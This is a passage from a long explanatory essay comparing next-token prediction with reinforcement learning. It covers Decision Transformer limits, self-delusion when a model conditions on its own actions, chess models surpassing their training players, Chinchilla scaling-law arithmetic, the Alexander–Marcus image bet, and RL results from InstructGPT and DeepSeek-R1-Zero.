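| Connect Four against an opponent with some randomness | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

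These are small tasks, and each figure averages only three training runs. But the results help explain why Decision Transformer had looked so strong. It was tested on Atari games and walking robots, where the same actions nearly always bring the same results. Conversations and driving are much less predictable.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A predictor can also go wrong when its demonstrators knew something that the records leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, gives an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The logs record which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

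A perfect predictor of these logs gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert opens box 1, the predictor gives the prize a probability of 1, which is correct because the expert never makes a mistake. But suppose the predictor chooses instead, and samples box 1 at random. With box 1 in the history, it again gives the prize a probability of 1, although the true chance is 50%.

With θ for the location of the prize and a for the chosen box, the two calculations are:

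P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

The sums run over both possible locations. The first line treats the choice as an observation, so the choice reveals where the prize is. The second treats it as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means something other than the expert's knowledge determined it. An agent that uses the second line can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues call the error in the first line a self-delusion.

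When the agent makes only one choice, the delusion just gives it a false expectation, because nobody could do better than a random guess. The delusion hurts performance when the agent has to learn from several attempts. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who plays a machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

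Suppose a predictor of this expert pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The predictor treats its own pull as the expert's choice. The expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best one, so the pull makes the odds that lever 3 is better than any given rival six times as high. The missing payout only divides those odds by three, so the predictor ends up with twice its earlier odds on lever 3 after watching it fail. If it treated the pull as an intervention, the odds would fall to a third of their earlier value.

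Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each of two methods. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best lever in one run and kept returning to a bad one in the other two. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly on the best lever in all three. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but the results fit what the calculation suggests.

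A language model faces the same problem when it continues its own text. The user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but the model receives both as the same kind of token. For example, people who write down the exact date of a minor treaty have usually looked it up. If a model that perfectly predicts human text samples a date more or less at random, it will continue as though the writer had looked it up, and may build an argument on the date. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes clear what the writer knew, and large when it doesn't. They add that training a new model on text an older one generated would only confirm the older model's delusions.

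Ordinary RL avoids the problem because it treats the agent's action as an input that someone sets, not as part of the sequence to predict. For predictors, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model chooses an action, the sequence continues from that action, and an expert reveals what they would have done at the same point. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues show that a model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions.

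This requires an expert who is present throughout training and knows the hidden facts. When the paper was written, it was still an open problem whether anyone could do the same with a fixed collection of records. Even a collection containing every possible sequence of actions and results would not show what the experts knew when they acted, so someone would have to supply assumptions about that.

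The delusion does not arise when the demonstrator has no information beyond what the records contain. The learning algorithms that Laskin and colleagues logged had to find each hidden goal by trial and error, and the logs included their attempts. This is probably part of why a model trained to predict the logs could learn from its own attempts. Most human writing doesn't meet this condition, because people leave out much of what they know.

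### Records without good behaviour

If no logged run from a given starting point reached the target, the denominator of the conditioning formula is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. A predictor could then output anything and still count as perfect, because that combination of starting point and target never appears in the data.

Decision Transformer found shortest paths after training on random walks, but it did poorly when trained on random data from a harder problem, controlling three simulated walking robots. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) reports scores on a scale where random movement gets about 0 and an expert gets 100. Decision Transformer averaged 3.9 with random data and 100.8 with a mix of expert and mediocre runs. A random walk through a small network will quite often find the shortest path, but a robot that moves its joints at random almost never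 takes several good steps in a row.

CQL averaged only 10.1 on the same random data, better than Decision Transformer but still very poor. Most of the failure therefore comes from the data, not from the choice of prediction over RL. Unlike any method limited to a fixed set of records, an RL system that can act in the environment can collect better data as it improves.

Random data was good enough for some other tasks in the same study. Emmons and colleagues trained a simple network on random movements, then gave it a particular end state to reach instead of a high return. It moved a door with a robotic arm in 95.8% of attempts and pushed an object in 81.8%, but turned a valve with a robotic claw in only 14.8%. It averaged 62% over five tasks, compared with 58% for an earlier method that collected new data as it learned. Random movement ends up in many different places, so the logs contain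 examples of how to reach most of them.

Sometimes the good behaviour is in the data but is extremely rare. A perfect predictor would still have the right probabilities, but nobody could collect enough data to train one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a fully deterministic task with a good and a bad opening move. The agent that generated the data usually failed to take advantage of the good opening, so a predictor asked for an ordinary return favours the bad one. It favours the good opening only when asked for a return higher than the bad one can produce, and in a task of H steps, at most one run in 10^(H/2) achieves such a return. With 20 steps, that is at most one run in ten billion.

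A conventional planner can avoid this because it does not need complete examples of success. Suppose one driver always goes from home to the station and then gets lost, while another starts at a hotel, passes the station and reaches the airport. A planner can join the first driver's route to the station with the second driver's route from there to the airport. A predictor trained on these trips has no example of a trip from home to the airport. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give evidence that return-conditioned predictors cannot, in general, join parts of different runs in this way, even with infinite data.

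Results here also depend on what the user asks for. In simulated mazes where a robot has to combine parts of several logged routes, Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. The simple network from the goal-reaching tests averaged 53.5 when Emmons and colleagues asked it to reach a location, slightly above the published score of 50.6 for CQL. They suspect that specifying a location helps the network generalise across space in a way that specifying a number of points cannot.

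Asking for a higher reward than the data contains does not reliably fix the problem. On one of the walking robots, a reward target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. The data contained mediocre runs and expert runs with little in between. The network copied one group or the other, and it was impossible to tell from the target in advance which it would copy.

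### Does human text limit a predictor to human level?

For a language model, the question of coverage is whether a predictor trained on human writing can do anything that humans cannot. The case for a limit is that pretraining rewards a model for matching human text more closely, and that text contains very little superhuman work. A perfect predictor would therefore sound exactly like the people it learned from.

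Suppose a user types "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". Even if the model had somehow worked out a cure, writing it down would be a bad prediction, because people today follow those words with a statement that no cure exists or a false claim to have found one. Starting the prompt with the title page of a medical textbook from 2050 wouldn't solve this, because documents that begin that way today are mostly fiction or the work of people experimenting with prompts, and a perfect predictor would take that into account. Instruction tuning doesn't solve it either, because it trains the model to predict what a helpful answerer would write, and the answerer in the training examples doesn't know the cure.

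This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about prime factorization. The claimed human limit is on what a user can get out of the model, and an ability the model uses for prediction may never appear in its answers.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, replied to this objection in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and said a good enough model could extrapolate to such a person even if none exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said from the data of regular people. He argued that predicting people well means understanding the thoughts and feelings that produce their behaviour, so the model could guess what someone with a different mix of characteristics would do. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".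 He also thought it quite likely that this exact approach would not be the final form of general AI.

Sutskever's reply relies on the model generalising beyond its data in a helpful direction, which perfect prediction does not guarantee. When ordinary text contains the words "a very wise person would", an ordinary person usually wrote the rest of the sentence. A perfect predictor of that text would give an ordinary person's idea of wisdom. Real models might go beyond this and give real wisdom, but lower loss does not ensure it, and training that brings a model closer to the data could make it less likely.

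Experiments have shown that a predictor can surpass every individual it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict each game's written record one character at a time and never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

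The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable option more often. At the normal temperature, neither played better than the best players in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the best of them at any temperature.

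Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor sampled at the normal temperature cannot outperform the best player it learned from, assuming that every player contributes equally to the data in every position. The predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores. A low temperature makes its choice something like a majority vote. Suppose that in every position three players each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes. Sampling from a perfect predictor of all three at the normal temperature finds the best move 60% of the time, but always taking the most probable move finds it every time.

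Voting removes only the mistakes that players do not share. The moves in the data up to 1500 were less varied than those in the other two sets, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why that model failed to improve on its players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also warn that the result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot. Even the models that did improve on their players were slightly weaker than Stockfish on the easiest setting used in the test.

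Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model could surpass its sources. They built a network of facts about invented people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In a test of voting, each expert knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature.

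In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved does not apply here, because the experts no longer contribute equally on every topic. If lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors most of the text about medicine, a perfect predictor will be accurate on more topics than any one of them.

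The hardest questions had answers that no single expert knew. One expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, and the model had to combine the two to give the birthplace of the film's director. A model with a billion parameters had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. It got over 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step. So the model could combine knowledge from different experts, but it often failed to do so even in two-step problems where it had learned both facts.

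These results show that a predictor is not limited to the level of its best individual contributor. They do not show that it can go beyond what its contributors collectively know, as Sutskever's imaginary wise person would have to. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", the invention of abilities that none of the sources has. Experiment records in the training text don't limit a predictor to human ability either, but a user who wants the result of a new experiment is again relying on generalisation.

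### When the equivalence holds

The theorem about return-conditioning requires an environment with little or no luck, records that include the best achievable result, and a user who knows what that result is. The user can get around the first condition by asking for a high average return instead of a high actual one. The example of the two boxes shows that the demonstrators must also have acted only on information that the predictor has, unless the system treats its own actions as interventions. When all four conditions hold, a perfect predictor asked for the best return will act as well as an ideal reinforcement learner.

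Finding the shortest path through a small network meets all four conditions, but advising someone on how to run a company probably meets none of them. Success depends partly on luck, founders' accounts leave out much of what they knew, and nobody can say what the best achievable result would have been.

Adding a planner loosens some of these conditions. The planner can average over lucky and unlucky outcomes, and it doesn't need the user to name a target. It can also combine good parts of different records, so the records only have to cover the individual steps. But it still needs the information the demonstrators had. A planner that took its predictions directly from the logs of the two boxes would rate each box as certain to contain the prize. It also needs correct predictions for actions that nobody in the records took, and a predictor can have zero excess loss on every existing text and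 still be wrong about those actions.

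## The case that scale alone will close the gap, and what closing it costs

Supporters of scale think that making predictors larger would eventually reduce their excess loss enough to produce general intelligence, without any new ideas. Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much compute this would take.

### The scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI had built and trained it in much the same way as GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. The pseudonymous writer Gwern generalised from this in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. What he calls the strong version of the hypothesis is that researchers only need one architecture that keeps working as it grows. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge by itself, because it is the easiest way to do well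 on so much varied data. The weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, although they can enlarge each part once they have it.

Gwern traces what a model learns as its loss falls to explain why prediction should lead to intelligence. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character (a bit is about 0.69 nats). Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and after that each improvement is harder to get and looks smaller. In his example, Janelle eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit of loss at that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the mistake.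 Bringing a dead character back to life ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. By this stage, the remaining errors are mostly failures of memory, common sense and reasoning, so a model can only lower its loss by fixing them.

He admits that this argument did not convince him before GPT-3. It reminded him of AIXI, which also solves the whole problem in theory. Training might have required more text than exists, or a model many orders of magnitude too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss fell about as much as results from earlier, smaller models had suggested it would.

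He says the loss halved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller fall was enough to bring the new abilities. He estimated that a thousand times more compute would cut the loss further, by almost 30%, but he did not know what a model would gain from that, and he knew of nobody who did.

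### Alexander, Marcus and the image bet

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about this with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. Marcus had collected simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. He saw these failures, after so much money and data, as a sign that the models had no real understanding of the world.

Alexander replied that GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and that GPT-3 made fewer of these mistakes. The human brain has perhaps 100 trillion, though he called the comparison irresponsible. We can infer little about a system as large as a brain from the bad reasoning of one a thousand times smaller. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. Children are not missing a part that adults have, so he suspected that enough pattern-matching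 turns into an understanding of the world. He was close to 50–50 on whether this was true.

This reply rebuts the claim that GPT-3's failures proved scaling would fail, but it gives only weak grounds for expecting scaling to succeed. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that he had claimed to have evidence, not proof. He pointed to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests whose 442 authors had found that some abilities improved with scale and others would need new approaches.

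Even Alexander, who was defending scale, thought there was only a 40% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need no further paradigm shift, and at most minimal additions such as sensors and longer context windows. Marcus took the other side of the bet and put the chance that a shift was needed at 90%. The bet will be hard to settle because it is unclear whether RL on reasoning problems counts as a paradigm shift.

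Alexander's better-known bet was with a commenter called Vitor. Image generators in 2022 could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt had asked for it on the fox. Vitor thought that fixing this might be as hard as the whole problem of AI. They bet $100 on five prompts of this kind, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available system got every detail right in at least one image for three of the five prompts. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results:

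| Date | System | Prompts it got right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | A data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | The same company |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern as official judge |

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered the general skill of combining parts into a whole, because the prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four consecutive times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander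 responded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that his original post had already dealt with these objections. The post did include a more complicated prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, a failure he compared to a person losing track of a long instruction heard only once.

The bet is good evidence against Vitor's view that these prompts would require something close to full AI, but poor evidence about scale, because the systems in the table came from different companies and differed in much more than size.

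### What the argument from scale proves

The AI researcher Joar Skalse sets out the case for scale in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a post that collects objections to it. In slightly simplified form, the case goes like this:

1. Next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that anyone who solved it could solve every other problem in AI. For example, a good enough predictor could answer any question by predicting what an expert would write after it.
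2. Language models get steadily better at prediction with more parameters, data and training, and the level they are approaching is at least human.
3. So if developers keep scaling, they will eventually get human-level prediction and therefore AGI.

Skalse points out that this can't be right as it stands, because language models have been more accurate than people at guessing the next word since GPT-1, which was far below human level at answering questions.

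Gwern's suggested threshold has the same problem. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny that a model understood everything if it predicted every text that well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on 19 collections of text. It did better than 0.7 bits per byte on 13 of them, including ordinary web pages. But it got only 32% on a college mathematics test where guessing would get 25%. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure comes from different texts. Still, it seems that a model can match people's average loss by predicting easy words much better than they do and words that take thought much worse.

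The argument therefore needs a higher standard than human-level prediction. One version is that a model close to the lowest possible loss could do anything if prompted well, which is roughly the limiting case that Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kulveit agreed on. Another is that training towards that limit would build all the components of an intelligent agent somewhere inside the network. Skalse doubts this second version. Searching through moves was enough for a program to beat the best chess players, though people had assumed it would also need abstract ideas such as control of the centre. Similarly, a network might find ways to predict research papers that are no use for doing research.

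His most important objection concerns the first version. Imagine a program that stores its training text in an enormous table. To predict the next word, it looks up the preceding passage and returns how often each word followed it. If the passage isn't in the table, it gives every word the same probability. With enough text and memory, this program would get arbitrarily close to perfect prediction, so it satisfies the premises as well as a language model does. But nobody could build AGI this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those passages are nonsense, but nearly every sensible one would still be missing from the table.

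A defender of scale therefore has to claim that language models will get close enough to the limit with an amount of data and compute that people can obtain. Language models are far better than the table, since they make good predictions about passages that were not in their training data. Researchers have measured how much better they are.

### The price of halving the excess loss

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

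L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is an estimate of the entropy of the text. The other two terms make up the excess loss, with A/N^α due to the model's limited size and B/D^β to its limited training data. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it an excess loss of 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.25 nats per token.

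Halving A/N^α means multiplying the parameter count N by 2^(1/α), or about 7.7 with α = 0.34. Halving the data term means multiplying the amount of data D by 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms, and therefore the excess loss, takes about 91 times the compute.

This fit was flawed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and found that the formula matched them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. The original formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The refit implies about 20. Its values are E = 1.82, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so a halving takes 7.3 times the parameters,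 6.7 times the data and 49 times the compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text and got 0.353 for both exponents, so a halving takes about 7 times as many parameters and 7 times as much data.

The next table applies both fits to Chinchilla.

| Share of Chinchilla's excess loss that remains | Original fit | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
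| One half | 540 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens, 91 times the compute | 510 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens, 49 times the compute |
| One quarter | 4.1 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens, 8,300 times the compute | 3.8 trillion parameters, 62 trillion tokens, 2,400 times the compute |
| One eighth | 32 trillion parameters, 2,400 trillion tokens, 760,000 times the compute | 28 trillion parameters, 410 trillion tokens, 116,000 times the compute |

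The excess loss stays above zero for any finite model, and a developer can't make up for a shortage of text by building a larger one. According to the refit, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would still have about half of Chinchilla's excess loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the budget grows, so bigger models need proportionally more text.

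The lower rows of the table are much less certain than the top one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. A single halving already takes 49 or 91 times the compute, which is near or beyond the limit of that test. The table also assumes the methods of 2022, and better architectures or cleaner text would reduce the compute needed for each step.

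The two fits also differ on how much further the loss could fall. By the refit, Chinchilla's excess loss was 0.16 nats per token rather than 0.25, because more of its loss was entropy. That entropy remains hard to estimate. The estimates by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply that the best model they tested had an excess loss of about 0.017 nats per byte, but it could have been anything from zero to 0.074.

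### What a lower loss buys

An excess this small can still matter, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in every 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the murderer in a detective novel. If the probability a model gives to the right token in these cases rises from 1% to 90%, the model goes from almost always failing at these problems to usually solving them, but its average loss falls by only (ln 90)/10,000, or 0.00045 nats. That is about 0.3% of Chinchilla's excess loss on Epoch's refit.

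A model could also reduce its loss by 0.00045 nats by getting slightly better at predicting the punctuation in product listings. The scaling law predicts the total reduction, but not where it comes from. In practice, a falling loss has usually brought broad but uneven improvements.

Chinchilla and an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, are a good example because DeepMind used about the same amount of compute to train both. Gopher was four times the size, and Chinchilla learned from more than four times as much text. Chinchilla's loss on ordinary web pages was less than 4% lower (0.667 bits per byte against 0.691). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects, including college physics, where it scored 46% against Gopher's 34%. But it did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics,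 where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since certain subjects have only about a hundred questions, but nobody could have predicted them from the loss.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this disagreement as a dialogue between an invented believer and skeptic. The believer notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The skeptic answers that nobody wants next-token prediction for its own sake, that tests like MMLU mostly reward memorised facts, such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born, and that long tasks are a better measure. The believer is right that the trend in loss had held up remarkably well, but we need separate measurements to tell whether a given ability improves as loss falls.

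### Can anyone change the exponents?

The exponents determine how much more scale each halving takes. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.37, halving the data term would take only 4 times the text. Researchers have recently made progress in explaining the exponents, but they disagree about whether better data could improve them.

Most theories trace neural scaling laws to patterns in language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the observation that a few words are very common while most are rare. New words therefore keep appearing as a text gets longer, but at a falling rate. If the information in the text grows in a similar way, there is always something rare left to learn, and the model's loss falls as a power law.

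Cagnetta and colleagues go further and calculate an exponent from measurements of the text alone. Words that are further apart are more weakly related. In a small sample, random coincidences hide the weak relationships, so a model needs more data before it can learn anything from distant words. With P training tokens, the noise shrinks in proportion to P^(−1/2). If the correlation between words n tokens apart shrinks as n^(−β), the model can use words up to about P^(1/(2β)) tokens back. If the remaining uncertainty also falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), the excess loss shrinks as:

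P^(−γ/(2β))

(This β describes correlations in the text and is not the β in the Chinchilla formula.) In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Doubling the distance that a model can use therefore takes about 3.4 times the data and removes only a fifth of the excess loss. The resulting exponent for how excess loss falls with data is 0.185, and for a collection of Wikipedia articles it is 0.141. Both exponents matched how the loss fell in small models that they trained on the same texts.

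At those rates, halving the excess loss would take about 42 times the data for the stories and 136 times for Wikipedia, far more than the 7 or 12 times in the Chinchilla fits. These experiments only tested relationships across a few dozen tokens, so it would be a mistake to apply the higher multiples to frontier models. But the experiments suggest that the amount of data needed depends on the kind of text, so developers might be able to reduce it by choosing their data well.

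*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents instead come from very general features of language models, such as the function that turns their outputs into probabilities. On this view, changing the data or the architecture changes only the coefficients, A and B. A method that halved both coefficients would reach the same loss with 1/49 of the compute, according to Epoch's refit. But each further halving of the reducible loss through scaling would still take 49 times as much compute.

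The evidence so far is mixed. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on random walks through networks of points, designed to have no power laws in their correlations. The loss still fell as a power law, so the patterns of language can't be the only cause of power-law scaling. They then trained models on increasingly simplified versions of language, and the exponents changed steadily as the language got simpler, which suggests that the exponents depend on the data.

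No theory yet shows how to achieve each halving with few resources. Cagnetta and colleagues think some undiscovered architecture might learn faster from limited data, but anyone who relies on that is arguing for more than scale.

### Bigger models in practice

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and presented as its largest model yet, was the best-known public test of more pretraining. It answered more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, the company's previous general model, and hallucinated less often. It was also better at mathematics and science, but it fell far short of o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering, in competition mathematics. OpenAI also tuned GPT-4.5 with human feedback, so its gains can't be credited to scale alone. Still, the results fit the scaling laws quite well, since a large increase in pretraining brought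 a moderate improvement in most areas. In some of those areas, RL had already brought a larger improvement for less money.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first major GPT model to use less than its predecessor. A company with a fixed budget will spend it wherever the next dollar helps most, and in 2025 that was often RL, so the drop in compute does not show that pretraining had stopped working.

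It is hard to tell whether the balance has shifted since, because there appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026. Without one, nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of larger pretraining runs from that of other changes.

### Money and text

Patel's believer thinks developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 before the cost reached 1% of the world's annual output. If GPT-4 was on the Chinchilla curve, that increase would remove about 76% of its excess loss by the original fit and 81% by Epoch's. Spending on the scale of a national railway boom would therefore halve the excess loss a little more than twice. The model would also need about 90 to 160 times as much text.

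The text is probably harder to find. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human writing, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. By Epoch's refit, cutting Chinchilla's excess loss to a quarter takes 62 trillion tokens, well within the estimate, but cutting it to an eighth takes 410 trillion, more than the estimated 300 trillion. By the original fit, a quarter takes 200 trillion and an eighth is out of reach. Developers can stretch the supply somewhat by reusing text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as new text. But much of the available text is of poor quality. Human text could therefore probably reduce a predictor's excess loss to about a quarter of Chinchilla's, and perhaps to an eighth.

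Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Patel's skeptic uses a rough estimate that an AI able to write a scientific paper reliably would need 10³⁵ operations of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, or 2,000 times Epoch's estimate of the whole stock. The skeptic put the shortfall at 100,000 times, based on the text that seemed to be available in 2023. Compute estimates like this depend on guesses about how low the loss has to go, and could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. But this one would have to be millions of times too high for human text to suffice.

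Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect data to be a blocker, partly because developers can generate more of it. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. But he thought models would never get anywhere near the lowest possible loss without synthetic data or self-play, in which they learn from their own attempts. The believer in his dialogue describes how this might work, using what is in effect reinforcement learning. A model that completes a long proof once in a hundred tries can learn from that success until it succeeds ninety times in a hundred, and then move on to longer proofs.

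## The case that prediction needs reinforcement learning added to it

All the leading AI companies now follow pretraining with RL. Defenders of this practice can accept that a perfect predictor would be extraordinarily capable, because their argument is mostly about efficiency. Halving a predictor's excess loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, and nobody can say beforehand which abilities will improve. With RL, a developer can choose an ability, such as solving mathematics problems, and train for it directly.

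### InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI gave an early demonstration with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to about 33,000. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers and then applied RLHF using the rankings.

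Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest tuned model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, the tuned models' answers contained made-up information about half as often (21% of the time against 41%).

So a modest amount of human feedback did more for users than a hundredfold increase in size. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more than the large one, and GPT-3 could also do some of what people asked with the right prompt. When the original model's prompt included examples of good answers, contractors preferred the largest tuned model 71% of the time, compared with 85% without them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the tuned models had learned from written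 answers as well. RL made the models worse at some reading and translation tests until the team mixed more next-token prediction into the RL stage.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested RL without giving the model written answers to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, using problems whose answers a program could check.

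For each problem, the model made 16 attempts. Each attempt i received a reward r, mostly for a correct answer, and training then weighted the attempt by how its reward compared with the others:

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is right, its weight is almost 4. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

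Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6% of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. After 10,400 training steps and about five million attempts, it solved 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score.

Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Accuracy jumped late in training when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Some of the improvement therefore came from RL teaching the model to use more inference-time compute.

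R1-Zero was not a good general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and scored only 46.6% on an instruction-following test. DeepSeek then built the full R1 model with written examples, more fine-tuning and some RL from preferences, which raised that score to 83.3%. The AIME score rose only to 79.8%, so pure RL had already provided nearly all the mathematical ability.

DeepSeek itself gives pretraining much of the credit. It concludes that base models already have a lot of potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out. The base model was trained on large amounts of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of its reasoning from models that already reasoned well.

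### Why RL helps a network that already predicts

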